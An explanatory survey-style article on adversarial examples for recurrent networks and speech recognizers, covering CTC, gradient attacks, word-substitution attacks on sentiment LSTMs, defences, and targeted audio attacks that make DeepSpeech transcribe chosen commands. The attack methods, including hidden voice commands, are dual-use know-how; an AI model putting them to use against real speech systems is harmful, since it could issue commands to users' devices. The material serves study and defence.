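# Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Networks and Speech Recognizers

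## How recurrent networks and speech recognizers read a sequence, and what an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. Researchers first noticed the problem in image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to see can move a photograph into the wrong class. Networks that read sequences, such as the words of a film review or the sound of a spoken sentence, have the same weakness. With speech the wrong answer can be a whole sentence, and some devices act on the sentences they transcribe. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, mention a video whose soundtrack hides a voice command that sends a phone to a malicious web page. (Strictly, they add, hidden commands of that kind are not adversarial examples, because they do not resemble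 any original recording.)

Work on the subject includes attacks, defences against them, and attempts to prove that no change to the input below a stated size can alter a network's output. All of it depends on how a recognizer converts sound to text.

### From waveform to spectral features

A recording reaches the computer as a waveform, a list of numbers called samples that give the air pressure at evenly spaced moments. Microphone speech often has 16,000 samples per second, each a 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767. As *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* explains, a wave needs at least two samples per cycle, so 16,000 samples per second can only capture frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. At that rate, a three-second command is a list of 48,000 numbers, and an attacker can slightly change every one.

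Most recognizers do not pass these numbers straight to the network. They first cut the waveform into frames, short slices that each count as one time step. DeepSpeech, the recognizer in several of the early attacks, uses 50 frames per second. OpenAI's Whisper takes a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds, so its windows overlap. For each frame the recognizer then computes spectral features, a summary of how much energy the sound has at each frequency. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, lay out the usual recipe:

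1. Subtract from each sample about 0.97 times the sample before it, which evens out the strong low frequencies and the weak high ones. Then multiply the frame by a bell-shaped curve, so that samples near its edges count for less.
2. Apply a Fourier transform, which splits the frame into its component frequencies, and square the size of each component to get its energy.
3. Add up the energies within triangular bands spaced along the mel scale, a scale of pitch as listeners perceive it.
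4. Take the logarithm of each sum.

The mel scale converts a frequency $f$ in hertz to $m = 1127 \ln(1 + f/700)$ mels. The first 1,000 Hz cover about 1,000 mels and the next 7,000 Hz only about 1,840 more, so the features describe low frequencies in finer detail, roughly as human hearing does. Step 4 produces log-mel features. Some systems, including DeepSpeech, apply one more transform and use the resulting "cepstral" coefficients, or MFCCs.

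Every step of the preprocessing has a derivative, so an attacker can calculate how the network's output would change if any one audio sample were slightly larger, and can do this for all the samples at once. Ryou and colleagues regroup the steps into a matrix multiplication, an entry-by-entry square, a second matrix multiplication and a logarithm, and the chain rule applies to all four. However, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, report that earlier researchers had found it difficult to optimise through this kind of preprocessing.

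### The recurrent network

A recurrent network (RNN) reads the frames in order and carries a vector $h_t$, the hidden state, from each step to the next. With $x_t$ for the features of frame $t$, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, write the plain version as

$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t), \qquad y_t = \mathrm{softmax}(V h_t).$$

The matrices $U$, $W$ and $V$ hold the weights that the network learns in training, and every time step uses the same three matrices. The function $g$ is a simple curve such as tanh, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. Because $h_t$ depends on $h_{t-1}$, a sound early in the recording, or an attacker's change to it, can affect the output much later.

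If the input is text, $x_t$ is a vector representing the word at position $t$. A film review classifier gives one answer for the whole review, so it computes that answer from the last hidden state, or from the average of all the hidden states, without using the outputs at each step.

Plain RNNs are hard to train on long inputs. Training sends a gradient backwards from the output to the earliest frames, with a multiplication at every step, and the product tends towards zero. If each step shrinks the gradient by a tenth, then after ten seconds of audio at 50 frames per second about $10^{-23}$ of it is left. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, gets around this with a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and with gates that control what happens to it:

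$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) && \text{(candidate)}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t && \text{(cell state)}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{(hidden state)}
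\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Suppose one entry of the old cell state is 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.2 and the candidate is −0.5. The new entry is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times (-0.5) = 0.62$. If the output gate is 0.5, the hidden state's entry is $0.5 \times \tanh(0.62)$, or about 0.28. When the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0, the old value carries over almost unchanged, and the gradient shrinks little as it passes back through the cell state.

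The loop in a recurrent network looks like an obstacle for an attacker, since the chain rule needs a computation without cycles. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, remove it by unfolding, which means writing out one copy of the network per time step. Three steps of the plain RNN become

$$h_3 = g\big(U\, g(U\, g(U h_0 + W x_1) + W x_2) + W x_3\big),$$

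an ordinary feed-forward network that is as deep as the input is long and whose layers happen to share their weights. Training relies on the same device. To train a network, one differentiates the error with respect to the weights and adjusts them. To attack it, one leaves the weights alone, differentiates with respect to the input, and adjusts that.

### From frame probabilities to text

At each frame, the recognizer outputs a probability for every symbol, for example the 26 letters and the space. These outputs are hard to match to the text because there are far more frames than letters, and nobody has marked which frames in the training recordings belong to which letter. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write in *Automatic Speech Recognition* that the average English word has about five letters and lasts 250 milliseconds in conversation, which is 12 or 13 frames at DeepSpeech's rate.

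Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) adds a blank symbol and lets the network emit exactly one symbol per frame, producing a string called an alignment. Merging runs of the same symbol and then deleting the blanks turns an alignment into text. The blank gives the network something to emit during silence. It also separates double letters, which would otherwise merge and turn "dinner" into "diner".

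A tiny case shows the arithmetic. Take three frames, the symbols a, b and blank (written `_`), and the target text "ab". Of the 27 possible alignments, five reduce to "ab": `aab`, `abb`, `a_b`, `_ab` and `ab_`. CTC defines the probability of a text $p$ as the sum over its alignments $\pi$, each with the product of its per-frame probabilities:

$$\Pr(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \text{ reduces to } p} \ \prod_t y_t[\pi_t], \qquad \text{CTC loss} = -\ln \Pr(p \mid x).$$

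An untrained network that gives each symbol probability 1/3 at every frame assigns 1/27 to each alignment. The total is 5/27, about 0.185, and the loss is about 1.69. Suppose the network instead gives 0.8 to a in the first frame and 0.8 to b in the third, with 0.1 for each of the other symbols in those frames, and keeps the middle frame at 1/3 each. The total rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37. The middle frame can stay uniform because CTC does not require a particular boundary between one letter and the next.

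Listing the alignments is hopeless for real recordings. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, gives their number, for $T$ frames and a text of $U$ letters without repeats, as $\binom{T+U}{T-U}$. That is 5 for the toy case and around $10^{40}$ for 100 frames and 50 letters. The way out is to merge any two partial alignments that have reached the same point in the text by the same frame. Write the target with blanks around every letter, `_a_b_`, and count the ways to be at each position:

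| Position in the target | After frame 1 | After frame 2 | After frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| blank | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| blank | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each entry is the sum of the entries in the previous column from which a path can reach it: the same position, the position above, and, for a letter that differs from the letter before it, the position two above. A complete alignment ends on the last letter or the final blank, so there are $4 + 1 = 5$ alignments. With probabilities in place of counts, the same table gives the exact CTC loss, using about ten thousand entries for the case with $10^{40}$ alignments. The computation consists of sums and products, so it too has a derivative, and an attacker can replace the correct transcript with a sentence of their own.

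Using the trained network requires decoding, which means finding the most probable text for the audio. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol at each frame and reduces the result. This finds the best single alignment, which may not produce the most probable text. Suppose that at each of three frames the blank has probability 0.6 and "a" has 0.4. The greedy choice is three blanks, which reduce to an empty transcript with probability 0.216. The text "a" has six alignments, each less likely than the three blanks, but their total probability is 0.688. Beam search corrects for this by keeping a limited number of candidate texts at each frame and adding up the probabilities of alignments that lead to the same text. Beam search is also the natural place to add a language model, a second model that scores how plausible a string of words is. CTC on its own treats the symbols at different frames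 as independent given the audio, so it learns little about which words go together. An attack has to work against the decoder the recognizer uses, and an input that works against greedy decoding may fail against beam search.

Many leading recognizers, including Whisper, now use attention instead of recurrence. Attention lets each step draw directly on the whole recording. The recurrent cases still matter because *CR-CTC* (2024) lists CTC among the prominent methods, and because the attacks require a gradient but not recurrence, so they can also be applied to attention models. They also matter because when Ryou and colleagues first proved robustness for a realistic speech classifier, that classifier used LSTMs.

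### What counts as an adversarial example

Let $C(x)$ be the network's final answer on an input $x$, whether a class or a transcript. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ and looks for the smallest one that produces a chosen answer $t$:

$$\text{minimise } D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } C(x+\delta) = t \ \text{ and } x+\delta \text{ is a valid input.}$$

"Valid" means, for instance, that every audio sample still fits into 16 bits. $D$ measures the size of the change, and three choices of it are common. $L_0$ counts how many entries differ, which suits text, where the attacker swaps whole words. $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single entry, so a limit on it still lets the attacker alter every sample slightly. None matches human perception exactly, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best.

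The problem as written is a targeted attack. An untargeted attack only requires some wrong answer, $C(x+\delta) \neq C(x)$. The two are equivalent for a classifier with two classes but very different for a speech recognizer. Carlini and Wagner point out that making a recognizer misspell "sentence" as "sentense" already counts as an untargeted success but hardly helps an attacker.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs, or attacks another model and hopes the resulting examples also fool the target. Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access in their image work and call this both conservative and realistic, since an attacker with query access can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting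 examples against the original.

When an attack succeeds, the size of its perturbation is an upper bound on the size of the smallest one that works. A failed attack establishes very little about robustness, because a better attack may exist. Only a proof gives a lower bound, and Carlini and Wagner reported in 2016 that proofs were much harder to carry out and that every attempt until then had relied on approximations.

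### Two ways to find the perturbation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest method, the fast gradient sign method. With $J(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$ and correct answer $y$, the perturbation is

$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Every entry of the input moves by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever increases the loss. A targeted attack uses the loss for the target answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it. A later refinement by Kurakin and colleagues takes many small steps and clips the total change to stay within $\varepsilon$.

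To explain why a single crude step works, Goodfellow and colleagues start with a linear score $w \cdot x$ with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. Moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. One second of audio has $n = 16{,}000$, so the score moves by $16{,}000\,\varepsilon m$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by only about $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon m \approx 126\,\varepsilon m$, if the weights are of similar size. Real networks are not linear, but designers make them behave nearly linearly so that they are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues give LSTMs as an example. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of $\varepsilon = 0.25$ gave a simple linear classifier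 an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper network one of 89.4%. A step that large is easy to see in a picture, though people can still read the digits.

Papernot and colleagues note that the method also works on recurrent networks as long as the loss has a derivative and the inputs are continuous. The second condition holds for audio but not for words.

The fast method makes no attempt to find the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner do. Their difficulty is that the constraint $C(x+\delta) = t$ is either met or not, which gives gradient descent no direction to follow, so they replace it with a penalty:

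$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ 0\Big).$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the network's score for class $i$ before the softmax. If the target's score is 2 and its best rival's is 5, the penalty is 3. Once the target's score reaches its best rival's, the penalty stays at zero and the optimiser works only on making $\delta$ smaller. A penalty built on the usual training loss keeps favouring higher confidence in the target even after it has the top score, which makes the perturbation larger than it needs to be. An attacker who wants a safety margin, for instance to help the example transfer to another model, can replace the zero with a negative number, so that the target's score has to exceed its best rival's by that number's absolute value.

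The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. If $c$ is too small, the attack fails. If it is too large, the penalty for missing the target dominates and the perturbation ends up larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest $c$ that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 steps of gradient descent in each. They tried seven penalties and found a factor of three in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which earlier papers had mostly recommended. They attribute its poor performance to a gradient that is tiny near the original image and large near the adversarial one, so no single $c$ works throughout the optimisation.

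The new attacks were designed to defeat defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded on 100% of images, with or without the defence.

### Decibels and word errors

Papers on audio attacks give the size of a perturbation in decibels, in two ways that are easy to confuse. Carlini and Wagner, in the audio paper, compare peaks. In the notation of Ryou and colleagues, who add the absolute value,

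$$\mathrm{dB}(x) = \max_i\, 20 \log_{10} |x_i|, \qquad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = \mathrm{dB}(\delta) - \mathrm{dB}(x).$$

This relative distortion is negative whenever the perturbation's peak is lower than the recording's, and more negative means quieter. The perturbation's peak as a fraction of the recording's is $10^{\mathrm{dB}/20}$, which is 10% at −20 dB, 2.8% at −31 dB, and 0.01% at −80 dB. In a 16-bit recording that uses the full range, 2.8% is a peak change of about 920 units, and 0.01% is about three. For a given recording, a limit on relative distortion is a limit on $L_\infty$.

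The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares average power instead:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. Flipping the sign of the relative distortion does not give the SNR, because relative distortion compares only peaks, while SNR also depends on how long the perturbation lasts. Suppose a one-second recording has a peak ten times its root-mean-square amplitude, and a perturbation has a relative distortion of −31 dB. The SNR is 11 dB if the perturbation stays at its maximum amplitude throughout, as it would with the fast gradient sign method, but 53 dB if it is a click one sample long. Without the audio files, either measure gives only loose bounds on the other.

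For the output side, the standard measure is the word error rate (WER):

$$\mathrm{WER} = 100 \times \frac{\text{insertions} + \text{substitutions} + \text{deletions}}{\text{words in the correct transcript}},$$

with the smallest number of edits that turns one text into the other. Jurafsky and Martin work through a telephone utterance of 13 words that a recognizer got wrong with six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, for a WER of 76.9%. Insertions can push the figure above 100%. Without an attacker, they put good systems of 2023 and 2024 at roughly 1.4% on clearly read audiobooks and 25.5% on dinner-party conversation recorded by distant microphones. In an attack, the meaning of the number depends on the reference text. Measured against what the speaker said, a high WER is a success for an untargeted attack. Measured against the attacker's chosen sentence, success is a WER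 of zero.

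## Changing a few words to mislead an LSTM that classifies film reviews

In 2016 Papernot and colleagues attacked two recurrent networks, an LSTM that labels film reviews as positive or negative and a small plain RNN that turns one sequence of numbers into another. They assumed white-box access to both.

For the review classifier, any wrong label counts as a success. That test is too weak when the output is a sequence of real numbers, because almost any change to the input alters such an output a little. The attacker therefore names a desired output $y^*$ and accepts anything within a distance $\Delta$ of it:

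$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that } \|f(x+\delta) - y^*\| < \Delta.$$

For a review, the size of $\delta$ is the number of replaced words. Finding the true minimum is usually infeasible, so Papernot and colleagues use derivatives to find an approximate solution.

### Which steps matter most

The Jacobian is the table of all these derivatives. Its entry $J[i,j] = \partial y_j / \partial x_i$ gives the change in output step $j$ per small change in input step $i$. Once the network is unfolded, the chain rule gives every entry, and a single hidden unit is enough to show how. Let $h_t = \tanh(u h_{t-1} + w x_t)$, and let $s_t = 1 - h_t^2$ be the slope of the tanh at step $t$. After three steps,

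$$\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial x_1} = (s_3 u)(s_2 u)(s_1 w) = w u^2 s_1 s_2 s_3, \qquad \frac{\partial h_3}{\partial x_3} = w s_3.$$

The first input reaches the last state through the recurrent weight $u$ twice, and the third input does not pass through it at all. The first input therefore matters more than the third if $u^2 s_1 s_2$ exceeds 1, and less if it is below 1. With $w = 1$ and a starting state of zero:

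| $u$ | Inputs | Slopes $s_1, s_2, s_3$ | $\partial h_3/\partial x_1$ | $\partial h_3/\partial x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.990, 0.998, 0.999 | 0.247 | 0.999 |
| 1.5 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.990, 0.978, 0.952 | 2.07 | 0.952 |
| 1.5 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.071, 0.199, 0.239 | 0.008 | 0.239 |

The first input has a quarter of the third one's influence when the recurrent weight is small, and about twice as much when the weight is larger. The last row has the same weights as the row above, but its first input is large enough to push the tanh onto its flat part, where small changes to that input hardly matter. So an attacker cannot tell from the weights alone which step to change, and has to compute the derivatives for each input sequence.

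The film review classifier averages the hidden states of all steps before classifying a review, rather than using only the last state. This favours early words, because the first word contributes to every term of the average and the last word to only one. In the table's first row, the derivative of the average state is 0.58 for the first input and 0.33 for the third, whereas the derivative of the last state alone is larger for the third input than for the first.

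### The word-substitution algorithm

Papernot and colleagues trained their LSTM on a little over 2,000 reviews and tested it on 500. The dictionary held 10,000 frequent words plus one symbol for all other words. The network represented each word by an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that serve as the word's coordinates. For every word in a review, the Jacobian shows which way to move each coordinate to lower the score of the current label.

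With an image, the attacker would simply move the pixels in that direction. With text there is almost certainly no word at the new point. The 128 coordinates allow $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, combinations of "up" and "down", and the dictionary offers some 10,000 words. The attacker has to settle for the real word whose direction comes closest. The algorithm has eight lines:

1. Store the classifier's label for the review, $y = f(x)$.
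2. Make a working copy $x^*$ of the review.
3. Repeat lines 4 to 6 for as long as $f(x^*)$ is still $y$.
4. Select a word $i$ in $x^*$.
5. Search the dictionary for the word $z$ that minimises $\| \mathrm{sgn}(x^*_i - z) - \mathrm{sgn}(J(x)[i,y]) \|$.
6. Put $z$ in place of word $i$.
7. End the loop.
8. Return $x^*$.

Line 5 subtracts the new word's embedding from the old word's because the attacker wants to move against the derivative. Suppose embeddings had only three coordinates, the current word was at (0.2, −0.5, 0.1), and the derivatives of the current label's score had the signs (+, −, +). The ideal replacement is lower in the first coordinate, higher in the second and lower in the third. A word at (0.1, −0.6, 0.0) is very close to the original but moves the second coordinate the wrong way. A word at (−0.9, 0.8, −0.7) moves all three the right way, so line 5 prefers it. That word is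 far from the original and probably means something quite different, but line 5 compares only signs and doesn't penalise distance.

Papernot and colleagues do not specify how to choose the word in line 4. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) explains that a later attack called TextBugger uses the Jacobian for that step too, ranking the words by their derivatives and starting with the most influential. Line 5 also keeps using the Jacobian of the original review, even after several words have changed. Even a recomputed derivative would be reliable only for small changes, and swapping a word is a large one, so the loop has to check the label after every swap.

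The attack changed the LSTM's label for every training review. It replaced an average of 9.18 words per review, or about 13% of the average length of 71.06 words.

For the second network, Papernot and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random sequences, each ten steps long, with five numbers per input step and three per output step. They made each output step depend strongly on the input one or two steps earlier. To alter one output step, the attack selects inputs with a large derivative for that step and small derivatives for the others. In the one example they show, the attacker changed one value at output step 5 and another at step 8 by making large changes at input steps 4 and 6. These inputs come one and two steps before the outputs, matching the delays built into the data, so the Jacobian evidently picked out the right ones. But they give no success rate, perturbation size or value of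 $\Delta$, and leave the measurements to future work. Their rule for the direction of the change can also be wrong, because it pushes an output up whenever the target is positive, even if the output is 0.5 and the target 0.2.

### What the 100% figure is worth

The classifier got 100% of its training reviews right and 78.21% of the test reviews, so it had largely memorised the training set. The attack figures come from that same training set, which could bias them in either direction. The network may be unusually confident about memorised reviews, which would make them harder to attack, or its decision boundary may be contorted and pass close to them, which would make them easier to attack. Papernot and colleagues also give no figure for random replacements, so the experiment does not show how much using the Jacobian helped.

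The more serious problem is that the altered text can be ungrammatical and may no longer mean the same thing. In the paper's example, the attack replaced the first word of a negative review that began "I wouldn't rent this one", producing "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." A person can still tell that the writer disliked the film, but the sentence is broken. The paper also says that the algorithm inserts words with highly positive connotations. After nine such replacements in a 71-word review, "positive" may no longer be a wrong answer. The paper leaves grammar and meaning to future work.

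### Keeping the meaning and the grammar

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked almost the same target, a 128-unit LSTM that averages its outputs over all steps. Their classifier was better, trained on 25,000 reviews and 90% accurate on unseen ones. The black-box attack uses no gradients. To replace a word, it takes the eight nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings adjusted so that synonyms lie close together, and drops any beyond a fixed distance. It then uses a language model to select the four that best fit the surrounding words, and picks the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. A genetic algorithm maintains 60 altered versions of the review, combines the most promising and replaces further words, for up to 20 rounds.

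On 1,000 test reviews that the LSTM had classified correctly, the attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words. So it works on reviews the LSTM was not trained on, even when it can't use words like "Excellent". In one negative review, the attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "kids" with "youngsters", and the LSTM then classified the review as positive. Twenty volunteers read 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment.

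Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, were less impressed. They list four constraints that an attack on text may have to meet: it should preserve the meaning, keep the grammar intact, stay close to the original wording, and not look suspicious to a reader. They asked people whether the altered reviews kept the original meaning, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. The attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70. Then they took a similar attack, TextFooler, and tightened its limits until judges on average agreed that the meaning had survived. Its success rate on film reviews fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. (The target in that test was BERT, an attention model, rather than an LSTM.)

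These findings are compatible, because a swap can change a sentence's meaning without changing its sentiment, and a sentiment classifier only has to get the sentiment right. If a reviewer hated the film, a clumsy rewording of the review doesn't change that, and a classifier that now labels it "positive" is wrong. The 13.9% figure therefore comes from a stricter test than the one that matters here.

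The largest reader study supports this, but only for some attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people original reviews and reviews altered by nine attacks. Readers correctly labelled 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. For a faster version of the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, they correctly labelled 84.2%, not significantly different from the originals. For two attacks that mask a word and use a language model to replace it, they correctly labelled 55.4%, barely better than guessing. That makes sense, since "wonderful" fits in most places where "terrible" does. Readers also recognised 60.3% of all the altered texts as the work of a computer, so an attacker who must get past a human moderator has a harder task than one who only needs to fool the classifier.

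LSTM classifiers without a defence remain easy targets. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, ran three attacks on an LSTM that reads film reviews of about 20 words:

| Attack | Source of replacement words | Accuracy (77.86% before) | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | synonym embeddings | 38.56% | 11.37% |
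| BAE | language model fills the gap | 24.95% | 11.75% |
| GAversary | embeddings that fit the surrounding words | 7.04% | 20.42% |

The first row is probably the most trustworthy. BAE is one of the two attacks whose output readers could barely label, and in a sample from Singh and colleagues it changed "tears" to "greed". GAversary, which Singh and colleagues developed, has no limit on similarity or part of speech, and sometimes replaces "the" with "per". Even so, A2T halves the accuracy by replacing about two words per review with synonyms.

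Automatic similarity scores do not reliably show whether an altered text has kept its meaning. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) fooled a bidirectional LSTM on 97% to 100% of texts across five misinformation tasks. Their altered texts in the fact-checking task scored between 0.81 and 0.84 out of 1 for similarity of meaning. Human judges rated a sample from that task, nearly all of it aimed at another model, and found the meaning preserved in 7% of cases, changed in 63%, and reduced to nonsense in 30%. In fact-checking, unlike in sentiment classification, a change in meaning ruins the attack because the altered claim may deserve a different verdict.

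The Jacobian can also help defend a network. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, compute an upper bound $M_{ij}$ on the size of every derivative of an LSTM cell, so a perturbation $\delta$ can change output $i$ of the cell by at most $\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|$. During training they penalise the sum of these bounds, which pushes the network towards small derivatives. Three synonym attacks cut the accuracy of an ordinary bidirectional LSTM on film reviews from 89.1% to between 0.2% and 1.6%. With the penalty, accuracy under attack was between 76.8% and 84.3%, and accuracy on unaltered reviews was 89.6%. These percentages come from running particular attacks on 1,000 reviews, so a stronger attack could lower them, although Bouri and Saoud call the result certified.

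### Perturbing a sequence as it arrives

All these attacks need the complete text before they can start. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin, 2020) removed that requirement with ideas from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system while it runs. The paper treats the hidden state as the system and the perturbation as the input that steers it.

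The attacker runs two copies of the network side by side, one on the clean input and one on the perturbed input, and keeps track of the gap $e$ between their hidden states. When a new input $x_t$ arrives, the attacker computes the derivative $B_t$ of the perturbed copy's next state with respect to that input, and adds

$$\delta_t = \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(B_t^{\top} e),$$

which widens the gap as fast as a change of size $\alpha$ can. This is the fast gradient sign method applied to one time step. It needs no future inputs, and past perturbations enter only through the current state, so the work per step stays constant however long the sequence is. At the very start the gap is zero and the formula gives no direction, so something has to nudge the two copies apart first. The attacker can also replace $e$ with the gradient of any function that grows as the classifier loses confidence in the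 right answer.

Deka and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a perturbation exists that drives the two states steadily further apart. The main condition is that the gap would keep growing even if the attacker stopped. In the one-unit network, this means $u \cdot s$, the recurrent weight times the tanh slope, stays above 1. The second row of the table above meets this condition, since $1.5 \times 0.952$ is 1.43, but the third row does not. No one-unit tanh network can meet it at every possible state, because the tanh maps the interval from −1 to 1 into itself, so the average of $u \cdot s$ over that interval must be below 1. The guarantee can therefore apply only while the states stay on the steep part of the curve.

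For a version of the perturbation that evolves continuously with the state, they also require that $B_t^{\top} e$ be zero only when the gap is zero, so that the input can always affect the gap. This is easy to check for a plain RNN with as many inputs as hidden units, but none of the networks in their experiments has equal numbers of the two.

Even when its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the states diverge, not that the label will be wrong, and it doesn't give a sufficient perturbation size. It is more useful for explaining where the weakness comes from. A companion bound on the gap grows exponentially with the influence of the recurrent weights but only linearly with that of the input weights, just as $u$ appears squared and $w$ only once in the three-step example. The recurrent weights are therefore the first place to look when trying to make a network more robust.

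In the experiments, the attack often worked without any check of these conditions. The accuracy of a plain RNN that reads images of handwritten digits one row at a time fell from 96% to 61.34% when each pixel could change by 0.05, and to 29.76% at 0.1. A second network recognised people's activities from motion sensors. The attack made it misclassify every sample of sitting and standing, but only 20.97% of those of lying down.

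Film reviews again required a dictionary search. For each word, Deka and colleagues took the 20 best suggestions of the language model GPT-2, given the four words before, and filtered them by part of speech. From the suggestions on the correct side of the computed direction, they chose the one nearest to the original word. Their attack goes through the review once, whereas Papernot and colleagues keep replacing words until the label changes. Deka and colleagues give two examples but no success rate. In one example, nine changes in 66 words switched the classifier from negative with 99.99% confidence to positive with 97.88%, but one of those changes replaced "really bad" with "really fantastic". The GPT-2 filter allowed this reversal of meaning because "fantastic" fits the context. Deka and colleagues also suggest attacking live speech commands, which need no dictionary because audio samples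 are plain numbers, but they did not test the method on audio.

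## Making DeepSpeech transcribe any chosen sentence

An attacker working with audio doesn't need the dictionary search, but the output is harder to control. A film review classifier chooses between two labels, whereas a speech recognizer can output any string of letters, and a targeted attack has to get every letter right. In 2018 Carlini and Wagner carried out such an attack on Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech, an LSTM network trained with the CTC loss. On their demonstration page, DeepSpeech transcribes one recording as "without the dataset the article is useless" and a nearly identical one as "okay google browse to evil dot com".

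### Hidden commands and near misses

Attackers could already make a recognizer transcribe a chosen command, but only by creating a new sound. *Cocaine Noodles* presented audio that machines interpret as speech and people hear as noise. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) developed the idea into two attacks.

The black-box attack computes the spectral features of a spoken command and turns them back into sound, losing any detail the features don't capture. Google's recognizer, tested on two phones, correctly identified 60% of the mangled commands and 85% of normal ones. People understood 41% of the mangled commands and 81% of normal ones. However, 94% of listeners' answers for the mangled "call 911" were right.

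For the white-box attack, Carlini and colleagues chose CMU Sphinx, a recognizer built on older statistical models instead of a neural network. They worked out which speech sounds a command needs and used gradient descent to find audio that Sphinx would match to those sounds. They built the audio one frame at a time. Each frame had 410 samples, but the first 250 overlapped with the previous frame and were already fixed, which left 160 to choose. They also tried to use only four frames per speech sound, where a human speaker might take a dozen, because Sphinx can recognize speech that is too fast for people to understand.

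To make the command work over a loudspeaker, they played and re-recorded the audio during the search, which took 32 hours for a single command. Sphinx then recognized the command 82 of the 100 times it was played from half a metre away. People made 377 attempts to transcribe the white-box commands and got the meaning right once. Still, anyone in the room would hear a burst of strange noise, and the method cannot start from an existing recording.

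Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, did start from existing recordings. Their recognizer resembled DeepSpeech 2, with seven layers of LSTMs that read the audio in both directions. They wanted to raise its word error rate, but a word error rate is a count and has no useful gradient. The CTC loss has one, but nothing guarantees that raising the CTC loss raises the word error rate. They therefore multiplied the error rate by a smooth factor:

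$$\Pr_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big[g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y}) < \gamma\big] \cdot \ell(\hat{y}, y).$$

Here $y$ is the correct transcript, $\hat{y}$ is the network's current transcript, $g$ is the score the network gives to each, and $\ell$ is the word error rate. Suppose $\hat{y}$ has a word error rate of 60%. If the two transcripts have equal scores, the first factor is 0.5 and the loss is 0.30. If $\hat{y}$ scores 2 higher than $y$, the factor is 0.977 and the loss is 0.59. The attacker can differentiate the loss, and it gets closer to the true error rate as the score of $\hat{y}$ rises further above that of $y$.

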